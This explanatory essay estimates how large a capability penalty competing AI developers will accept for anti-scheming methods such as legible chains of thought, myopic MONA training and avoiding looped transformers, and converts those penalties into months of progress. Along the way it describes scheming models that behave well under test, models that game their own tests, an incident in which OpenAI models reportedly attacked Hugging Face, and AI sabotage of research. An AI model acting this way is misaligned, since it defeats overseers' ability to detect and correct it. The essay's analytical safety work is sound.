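# How large a capability penalty racing AI developers will accept for safety

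## What is a capability penalty for safety, and why would competition limit it?

A small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their researchers know of methods that might make these systems safer, but some of those methods would also make the systems less capable, more expensive or slower to develop. A capability penalty is the performance, money or time a developer gives up by choosing such a method. Most of the literature calls it the alignment tax or safety tax, where alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. In the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, markovial and Dakara note that "tax" can mislead because the penalty includes developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money.

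### Paying the tax or reducing it

The EA Forum's reference entry *Alignment tax* credits an April 2020 talk by alignment researcher Paul Christiano with separating two approaches to the penalty, which is now the usual way to divide the subject. One approach is to persuade individual developers to accept the penalty, or to help several of them agree to accept it together. The other is to reduce the penalty, either by speeding up research on algorithms that developers already know how to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The underlying idea is older than the talk. Eliezer Yudkowsky titled a 2017 page *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. A developer will adopt the safer method once the penalty falls below the most it is willing to accept, so reducing the penalty and increasing developers' willingness to accept it can substitute for each other.

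Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI when ChatGPT was new, divides the penalty into parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. One part is the performance tax, which is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version of itself. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the model's scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. Leike proposes measuring such losses by how much more computation the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned one. If it needs T percent more, the tax is T percent. A model that must attempt every task twice and keep the better answer therefore has a tax of 100 percent. Leike gives 40 percent for a model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, but by the strict definition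 it should be 30 percent, since the first attempt is not extra.

A development tax is the money and effort spent on alignment, such as researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3, its underlying model, and most of that sum would not have risen with a larger model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before a model is deployed. OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an acceptably aligned product and later needed only about three, because it could reuse code and data. Leike did not expect that saving to last because he thought stronger models would at some point need new alignment techniques.

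These numbers are old, and they come from a kind of alignment that customers wanted anyway. Human raters on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. In Leike's terms that is a negative tax, so a company can adopt this kind of alignment without putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. Measures against deception by the model are a harder case, because customers may never notice the benefit.

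### How developers make a model, and what scheming is

A frontier model is one of the most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. Developers build one in two main stages. In pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

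Nearly all the scoring once came from human judgement. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers from rival companies, nonprofits and a government institute, describes the newer practice. The model first writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then gives an answer. Only the answer counts towards the score.

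No one writes goals into the model at either stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that developers grow AI more than they design it, and he compares studying the finished product to neuroscience. A developer can observe what a model does in tests without knowing why.

The worst problem that gap could hide is scheming, in which an AI system behaves well in training and tests in order to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) reserves the word for systems that do this to gain power for themselves or other AIs. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law and hides it well enough to look, from outside, as law-abiding as an honest colleague and more successful.

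Ordinary training is a poor remedy for deception because punishing a model for deceiving may only teach it to deceive more carefully, which looks the same to the developer as stopping. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason, before acting, about an explicit rule against covert actions. These are actions that deliberately withhold or distort information relevant to the task. Their rate fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other. But the models also became more alert to signs of a test, which by itself makes them behave better, and OpenAI could not say how much of the thirtyfold improvement would carry over to real use.

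### Training choices against scheming

Researchers have therefore proposed training methods that either keep a model's reasoning open to inspection or remove the reward for long hidden plans. Four of these proposals come up repeatedly, and each could make a model less capable.

The best-known example is keeping the written chain of thought legible. In a transformer, the standard language model design, any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. A plan that needs much thought should therefore leave traces that a person or a second model can read. After several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, that reading the chains of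 thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

Keeping a model's reasoning legible can mean giving up some capability, because the most effective training may not produce legible reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning can push a model's reasoning away from readable English, and they suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model if monitoring gets worse. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a milder option, which is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor at about the same ability, but it needs more computation for each answer and gives up a little capability. OpenAI calls the difference a monitorability tax.

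A related choice is not to train against the chain of thought, which means leaving its contents out of the score. Penalizing a model for writing down a bad intention can teach it to stop writing such intentions down, even if it still has them. The capability penalty arises because a developer who never grades the reasoning cannot correct faulty steps directly, which would help most on tasks where the final answer is hard to check. Korbak and colleagues concede that grading the reasoning might improve alignment, and they think a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of legibility for a large gain in alignment.

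OpenAI has tried to follow the rule against grading models' reasoning during training since its first reasoning model, but has found this hard. It disclosed that automated graders had scored the reasoning by mistake in some training runs. Redwood Research, a safety research group, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Pachocki adds that care alone can't remove the difficulty, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

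The remaining two proposals reach further into how the model learns and computes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. At each step the training pushes the model to maximise

r(now) + γ · r(next step) + γ² · r(the step after) + …

where r is the reward and γ, a number no greater than one, sets how much the future counts. A model can therefore learn to do something useless or harmful now because it pays off ten steps later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, cut the sum off after its first term and add an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will prove:

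r(now) + approval(now)

The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its results. The model can still follow long plans, but the training favours only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. Under the modified training, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on proper tests that the researchers had held back, so the apparent penalty was actually a gain.

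That result comes from a two-step task, and the experiments concern cheating on rewards rather than scheming itself. Applying it to scheming is an inference, though a natural one, since behaving well now to gain power later is a long plan with a delayed payoff. The method reduces capability when it discourages good actions that the overseer doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled the best human players and turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have trained it away. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems' dangers were too limited to justify the loss of capability.

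The last proposal is to avoid designs in which the model reasons internally, without writing. A looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text, and no person can read those intermediate steps. Kahn mentions studies in which looped designs matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computation. By those figures, a developer who avoids looped designs would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance, which is a tax of 100 to 900 percent on Leike's scale. Kahn does not name the studies, and research results of this kind are not measurements of any commercial model.

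Even so, OpenAI used the technique in part of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, though its researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was not reassured, and Semafor quoted his remark that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Pachocki attributed the weakening of chain-of-thought monitoring to other causes, including better pretraining. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that stronger pretraining and some design changes each improve a model's ability to reason without writing. If that holds, the capability penalty for keeping reasoning legible will grow, because a developer would have to forgo ordinary improvements as well as exotic ones.

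### Why competition would limit the penalty

A developer's lead over a particular rival is the number of months between the developer reaching a capability and the rival reaching it. The rival's lag is the same number. Some rivals publish the trained parameters of their models, which lets anyone run and retrain them. A developer cannot recall one of these open-weight models after publishing it, and customers who dislike the limits of a closed model can use an open-weight one instead.

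If two developers have equally capable models and one adopts a safer method that weakens its model, customers who care about the lost ability will move to the other. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, because businesses that use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he admits the products differed in other ways too.

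Developers also compete for talent and investment. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that whoever moves first can secure scarce researchers, data and hardware before the others. Investors, who pay for the computation, have bet heavily on AI. Roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A developer that loses revenue and staff this year can train less next year, so if it alone accepts a large capability penalty, it may fall behind rivals that don't use the safer method.

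There are good objections to the claim that competition keeps the penalty small. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If first movers gain little in AI, they argue, the pressure to cut corners is weak. Companies also lose reputation and face lawsuits when their products do harm. But markets reward safety only as far as buyers can see it, and scheming is by definition hard to see. Leike makes an exception for AI systems that do alignment research inside a company, because they don't compete in the market. If that work would cost 1 percent of a new model's development budget without an alignment tax, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to only 11 percent.

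Taken to its extreme, the competitive argument implies that no developer ever accepts a capability penalty. Only safety methods with no penalty would then survive, so safety would depend on reducing the penalty. At the opposite extreme, developers accept a penalty of any size because they believe a scheming system could ruin everyone, themselves included. Neither extreme fits what Pachocki wrote in September 2026. He wrote that OpenAI steers its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own where needed, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars.

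Working out where developers fall between the two limits requires converting a loss in test scores or computation into months of progress, because a lead is measured in months. A developer half a year ahead can absorb a delay that would drop a developer with a two-week lead into second place.

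## How many months of progress does a percentage penalty cost?

A developer whose safer method weakens its new model ends up roughly where it would have been some months earlier without that method. To find the number of months, divide the loss by the speed at which models normally improve on the same scale:

months lost = (size of the loss on a scale) / (monthly growth on that scale)

If models gain 2 points a month on some index and the safer method takes away 6, the method sets a developer back three months. This division requires steady progress on the index, so that a point always stands for about the same amount of time. Training computation and the length of the tasks that models can finish double every few months, so for them the calculation uses logarithms, which grow steadily.

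The result applies to a one-off penalty, after which the developer progresses at its old speed. If a method slows progress for as long as the developer uses it, the developer falls further behind every month, and the rule underestimates the total delay. Some penalties are already measured in months, such as the nine months OpenAI spent turning GPT-3 into an acceptable product. A delay like that can hurt sales more than research, because a company can train its next model while it aligns the last one.

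### Effective compute

Developers get better models partly by using more computation for training and partly by finding better algorithms that need less of it. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by those efficiency gains. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as the key input to AI progress, on the grounds that one unit of computation today can do what took two or more units a year ago.

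Suppose training runs use 5 times as much computation each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 15 times a year. Call that yearly factor G, and suppose a safer method needs k times as much computation as the ordinary one to reach the same capability. The developer reaches that capability only when its effective compute has grown by a further factor of k. In t months effective compute grows by G^(t/12), so

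G^(t/12) = k, which gives t = 12 × ln k / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a method that needs 25 percent more compute, k is 1.25 and t is 12 × 0.223 / 2.708, almost exactly one month. Needing twice the compute costs 3.1 months. Needing ten times as much costs about 10 months, which is little more than three times the cost of a doubling, since ten is a bit more than three doublings.

It is easy to put the wrong k into this formula, because a percentage penalty can mean either extra compute or wasted compute. A method that needs 25 percent more compute has a k of 1.25. A method that wastes 25 percent of the compute leaves three quarters of it useful, so its k is 1.33 and it delays progress by 1.3 months. The difference grows with the percentage. A method that needs 90 percent more compute has a k of 1.9, but one that wastes 90 percent has a k of 10. On the research figures that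 Kahn reports, avoiding looped transformers would delay progress by three to ten months.

The compute half of a G of 15 is fairly solid. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold a year. Needing twice as much compute sets a developer back 3.3 months at the low end of that interval and 2.9 months at the high end, a small difference.

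The algorithmic half is much shakier. The figure of 3 times a year comes from older work, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates about 6. The paper uses three families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained in several sizes. Models in the same family share algorithms and data and differ only in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds by itself. The paper then subtracts the part that extra compute explains from the growth in frontier models' capability and credits the rest to better algorithms.

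With 6 in place of 3, G becomes 30 and every overhead causes a shorter delay. A 25 percent overhead delays a developer by 0.8 months, a doubling by 2.4 and a tenfold overhead by 8.1. But 6 is a central estimate with a range from 1 to 50. At 1, where algorithms don't improve at all, the delay from a doubling is 5.2 months, and at 50 it is 1.5. Most of the spread comes from the Llama 3.1 family, in which extra compute raised capability less than in the two older families. Ho and colleagues say they don't know why and are more suspicious of that result.

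There is a way to avoid estimating algorithmic progress at all, using the same paper. Ho and colleagues put all models on a single capability scale, on which the frontier rises 0.55 units a year. Averaged over the Llama families, multiplying compute by k adds 0.168 × ln k units, so

t = 12 × 0.168 × ln k / 0.55

A doubling corresponds to 2.5 months of progress by this method. Using each family's slope instead of the average gives 1.8 to 3.0 months, a much narrower range than the one above. However, these slopes come from Llama models that are now old, and extra compute may add a different amount of capability today, especially when developers use much of it for reinforcement learning.

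The gap between American and Chinese AI offers a rough check on the formula. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article about the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the American advantage in compute at around ten times and the resulting lead in model capabilities at about seven months. For a tenfold advantage, the formula gives 10.2 months with G at 15 and 8.1 with G at 30, which is somewhat too high. However, a country's total stock of chips is a poor guide to the compute behind its best model, and Chinese developers may make up some of the difference by learning from American work.

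### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has people do the tasks to find out how long they take, has models attempt the same tasks, and plots the resulting horizons against the models' release dates. The horizon has grown by doubling, so the rule becomes

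t = D × log₂(1 / (1 − p))

where D is the doubling time in months and p is the fraction by which the safer method shortens the horizon. A method that halves the horizon costs exactly one doubling time. A method that shortens it by 20 percent costs 0.32 of a doubling time.

The remaining choice is the doubling time, D, and METR's estimates of it differ by more than a factor of two. METR's original estimate was 7 months, and at that pace a 20 percent shorter horizon loses 2.3 months of progress. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196.5 days (about 6.5 months) over the whole series, but 130.8 days for models since 2023 and only 89 days for models since 2024. The same reduction is a loss of 1.3 months at a doubling time of 4 months, which is close to the figure for models since 2023, and 0.9 months at 89 days.

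The shortest doubling time is estimated from the fewest models, so I would not build a policy on it alone. The researchers who measure horizons have reservations too. METR said in January that even the revised set of tasks had relatively few that the latest models could not do. By 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in METR's end-of-year update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

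The conversion is less sensitive to errors in the data than a forecast is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact, leaving out failed attempts and tasks that no one finished. Counting the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

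The conversion needs only the doubling time and the ratio between two horizons, one with the safer method and one without. An error in the human times that multiplies both horizons by the same factor cancels out. ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could still matter, because the measured growth of the horizon would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Testing this requires data METR has not released.

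### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score for each model. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues with a friendlier scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Scores at the frontier have risen in nearly a straight line, so no logarithm is necessary:

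t = 12 × (points lost) / (points gained per year)

At 15 points a year, a loss of 3 points equals 2.4 months of progress. That rate comes from an Epoch AI analysis, which found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The newer figure, from November 2026, is 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, which makes the loss 2.6 months. GPT-6 Astra fits this trend, since it scored 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 and about thirteen months later.

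The index also makes it possible to compare the three scales. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on the original scale of Ho and colleagues and 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals about 24 points. With that conversion, the Llama slopes imply that doubling training compute adds about 2.8 index points. Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula linking capability to time horizon, and by that formula a model that is 3 points weaker has a horizon about 37 percent shorter. Losing 3 index points, halving training compute, and shortening the time horizon by somewhat more than a third are therefore nearly the same setback, each equal to roughly two and a half months of progress at recent rates. The estimates agree partly because they share data, and the fit to time horizons predates the strongest current models.

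| Scale | Growth rate | Loss from the safer method | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 15 times a year (compute 5, algorithms 3) | 25% more compute needed | 1.0 |
| Effective compute | 15 times a year | twice the compute needed | 3.1 |
| Effective compute | 15 times a year | ten times the compute needed | 10.2 |
| Effective compute | 30 times a year (compute 5, algorithms 6) | 25% more compute needed | 0.8 |
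| Effective compute | 30 times a year | twice the compute needed | 2.4 |
| Effective compute | 30 times a year | ten times the compute needed | 8.1 |
| Time horizon | doubles every 89 days | 20% shorter horizon | 0.9 |
| Time horizon | doubles every 4 months | 20% shorter horizon | 1.3 |
| Time horizon | doubles every 7 months | 20% shorter horizon | 2.3 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 15 points a year | 3 points lower | 2.4 |
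| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | 3 points lower | 2.6 |

### Why faster progress makes the same percentage cheaper

Each formula divides by the growth rate, so the faster models improve, the fewer months it takes to make up a given loss. Three index points took four and a half months to gain at the pace before April 2024 and take a little over half that now.

The pace may have risen again since. METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, examining the company's data on training, compute and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the benchmark index Anthropic uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a pace of 15 points a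 year rose by that factor, a 3-point loss would equal 1.3 months of progress instead of 2.4, with a range of 0.9 to 1.6.

I consider this plausible but poorly documented. Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and METR said the company had removed most of the evidence it found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that the pace has not changed apart from one sudden step at Anthropic's Mythos model. The faster trend appears when unreleased models are included.

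Other evidence suggests that growth is slower, in which case a given penalty would set a developer back by more months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what models can do in actual work. In OpenAI's data on its own internal tasks, the horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, a 20 percent loss would set a developer back 3.9 months instead of 1.3. A developer that cares more about useful work than test scores should probably expect longer delays than the table implies.

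Compute growth may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months, a length beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense, around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and a tenfold overhead would set a developer back 11.7 months instead of 10.2. Epoch AI also notes that the top developers have been increasing their share of the world's AI compute, which can't continue indefinitely. Once it stops, their growth would depend on chip production, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year. At that rate, with algorithms still improving 3 times a year, a twofold overhead would set a developer back 4.1 months and a tenfold one 13.7.

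Faster progress does not reduce the competitive disadvantage of a capability penalty, because it shortens both the penalty and the developer's lead, measured in months, by the same proportion. Suppose a developer is 7 index points ahead of its rival and gives up 3 of them. At 14 points a year, it loses 2.6 months of a six-month lead. At 28 points a year, it loses 1.3 months of a three-month lead, which is the same three sevenths of its advantage.

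Faster progress does help the careful developer when the rival's lag is fixed in months. Suppose the rival needs half a year to copy the leader's published methods, however fast the leader moves. Doubling the speed of progress then turns a 7-point lead into a 14-point lead, so a 3-point penalty takes up 21% of the lead instead of 43%. The months in the table therefore mean little unless we know what sets the rival's lag, and any comparison has to use the same growth rate for the lag and the penalty.

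### Where the conversion breaks down

People usually report a capability penalty as a drop of so many percentage points on some benchmark, and that is the form the rule handles worst. Scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They stay low while the questions are too hard, rise quickly through the middle and flatten near the top. Ho and colleagues write this as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

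where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a sets how steeply the score climbs. Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score implies, which is D plus ln(score / (1 − score)) / a.

A drop of two percentage points represents a larger loss of progress when a model's score is near 100 percent than when it is near 50. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the value that Ho and colleagues fix for a common-sense test called WinoGrande, a fall from 50 to 48 percent means a loss of 0.08 units, or 1.7 months. A fall from 97 to 95 percent means a loss of 0.53 units, or nearly a year. On a steeper benchmark, both losses would be smaller, but the second would still be more than six times the first.

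Scores near the top are also the least reliable, because wrong answer keys and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent. If a benchmark is too hard for both versions of a model, both score zero and the benchmark can't detect a penalty. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark in its index, so readers can check where a score falls on the curve before interpreting a lost point.

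Single benchmarks are poor substitutes for the broader scales. Ho and colleagues tested how well various scores predict METR's time horizons. Their combined scale explained 85 percent of the variation in time horizons among models held back for checking, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, were worse than useless.

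The index's errors are about as large as the penalties one might want to detect. In Epoch AI's table, the 90 percent interval around a recent frontier model's score often extends 2 to 3 points either side. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points equals 2.6 months of progress, so a comparison between two companies' models can easily miss a penalty of that size or show one that doesn't exist. A developer can measure a penalty more accurately by training two versions of the same model and giving both the same tests, since part of the error then affects both alike. Outsiders almost never see such a pair.

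A loss may also reduce one skill and leave the others unchanged. Lee broke the index down by subject for Epoch AI in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's Astra scored 166 overall, 2 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, 3 points below Fable 5.1. At a rate of 14 points a year, Astra is nearly two months ahead overall and two and a half months behind in software engineering, which many business customers pay for.

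If a safety method damaged only programming ability, the combined benchmark score would hide the damage because the other benchmarks would dilute it. For a company that earns its money from programmers, the programming score is the right one to convert into months of progress, preferably using the growth rate for programming.

Some penalties, such as Leike's performance tax, arise at run time, when people use the finished model. They raise the cost of an answer without necessarily lowering its quality. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that spends more computation on each answer, on the same day. They scored 158.7 and 161.7 on the index. A developer whose safer method had lowered its model's score by those 3 points could perhaps recover them by letting the model work longer, and would then spend more money instead of losing two and a half months of progress.

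A run-time overhead raises the price of running a model, so it should be converted into months using the rate at which chips get cheaper, not the growth of training compute. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips improves 1.49 times a year. At that rate, cheaper chips take almost three months to offset a 10 percent overhead and 21 months to offset one that doubles the price. The effective compute formula gives a misleadingly small answer of 0.4 months for the 10 percent overhead that worried Leike.

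Better algorithms would shorten the wait, but they would not help against a rival that buys the same chips and benefits from the same falling costs. The rival's product stays 10 percent cheaper to run for as long as the careful developer keeps the safer method. The overhead also reduces how many copies of the model the company can run on a fixed stock of chips, and if those copies do research, the developer loses some of that research every month.

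## Does a penalty grow when AI systems help to build their successors?

A safer method that slows a developer's research every month imposes a recurring penalty. If it slows progress by 10 percent, the developer makes 10.8 months of progress in its first year and ends that year 1.2 months behind a rival that started level with it. After two years it is 2.4 months behind. A one-off penalty of three months is larger at first, but the recurring penalty exceeds it after two and a half years.

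An overhead that applies to every model can delay a developer by a fixed amount, so it is not necessarily recurring in this sense. Suppose each of the developer's models needs 25 percent more training compute than the unsafe equivalent. At the growth rates used above, the first of these models arrives a month late, and so does the tenth, because the developer's effective compute still grows as fast as its rival's. The lag increases only if the overhead increases or if the method slows the research that makes models better. An overhead that rose from 25 percent to 56 percent and then to 95 percent would add about a month to the lag with each rise. Keeping reasoning legible may have a growing overhead if stronger pretraining keeps improving what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

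A safety method that makes AI systems less capable can directly slow research once those systems do part of it.

### Two developers

Take two developers, A and B, with equal staff, chips and models. Let one unit of progress be what the people at either company achieve in a month without AI. A's models add a further h units a month, so

pace = 1 + h

If h is 1, A makes 2 units of progress a month. B uses a safer method that makes its research models 10 percent less useful, so they add 0.9 units and B's pace is 1.9. B is only 5 percent slower than A because people still do half the work. For any loss of usefulness p,

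slowdown = p × h / (1 + h)

where h / (1 + h) is the share of progress that comes from AI. If AI contributes nothing to research, the slowdown is zero, and any gap between the two companies stays the same number of months. If AI does almost everything, B loses nearly the full 10 percent, or 1.2 months a year.

Better models probably help more, so h should rise as the companies progress. Suppose it starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every 24 units of progress. The table shows B's lag with and without this assumption.

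| Case | Lag after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Capability gap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B loses one month at the start, then has equally useful models; AI's help grows | 1.0 months | 1.0 months | 1.0 months | 9 units |
| B's research models are 10% less useful; AI's help stays constant | 0.6 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 4 units |
| B's research models are 10% less useful; AI's help grows | 0.7 months | 1.6 months | 2.6 months | 22 units |

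A company that is delayed once by a month follows the same path as its rival, one month later. At each level of capability, its models help to build their successors as much as the rival's did, so the lag stays at one month. The gap in capability still grows, because the rival makes more progress each month as its models improve.

When B's research models are always 10 percent less useful, the lag widens every year, and faster as AI takes over more of the work, but never by more than 1.2 months a year. The compounding that people fear from this loop appears mainly in the capability gap, which is 22 units in the last case and 4 if AI's help stays constant. Customers compare the models on sale today, so the capability gap may matter more to them than the lag.

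B could avoid the recurring penalty by selling the safer model and keeping an unweakened one for its own research. But a scheming model could do a great deal of harm in that research. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warns that sufficiently capable models could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

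### How strong the feedback is now

The size of the effect depends on the share of progress that comes from AI, which nobody measures directly. Anthropic's figures give some idea. The company said in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolated these data and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

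Neither figure measures the speed of progress. A company could have AI write all its code and still wait for people to decide which experiments to run. The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the review behind the doubled pace mentioned above. METR's staff, who also interviewed about 15 employees, were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they tentatively estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration today, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

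These numbers can be used in the formula above. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, or 40 percent of current progress. A method that made Anthropic's research models 10 percent less useful would then slow the company by 4 percent, or about half a month a year. METR would not have been surprised by a true pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, which would make the delay 0.2 or 0.6 months a year. All three estimates are probably somewhat low, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during METR's baseline period.

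The effect may be smaller. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Infobae, METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

Anthropic's own estimates have been slightly lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The technical report on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. METR attributes the difference from its own figure to newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic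 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a reply that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Employees gave far higher numbers. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised the report's staff survey for its sample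 size, framing and coarse questions.

Even a real twelvefold speed-up on some tasks could only double the overall speed. If AI did 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45 percent took as long as before, the whole would take about half as long.

A separate question is whether the loop is self-sustaining, meaning that each better model speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement at least as quickly, without additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the loops were not yet self-sustaining. METR's review, published two months later, does not contradict them. It measured Anthropic's pace while the company's compute was still growing, and the staff METR interviewed said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. METR found signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It also saw no important bottleneck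 in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

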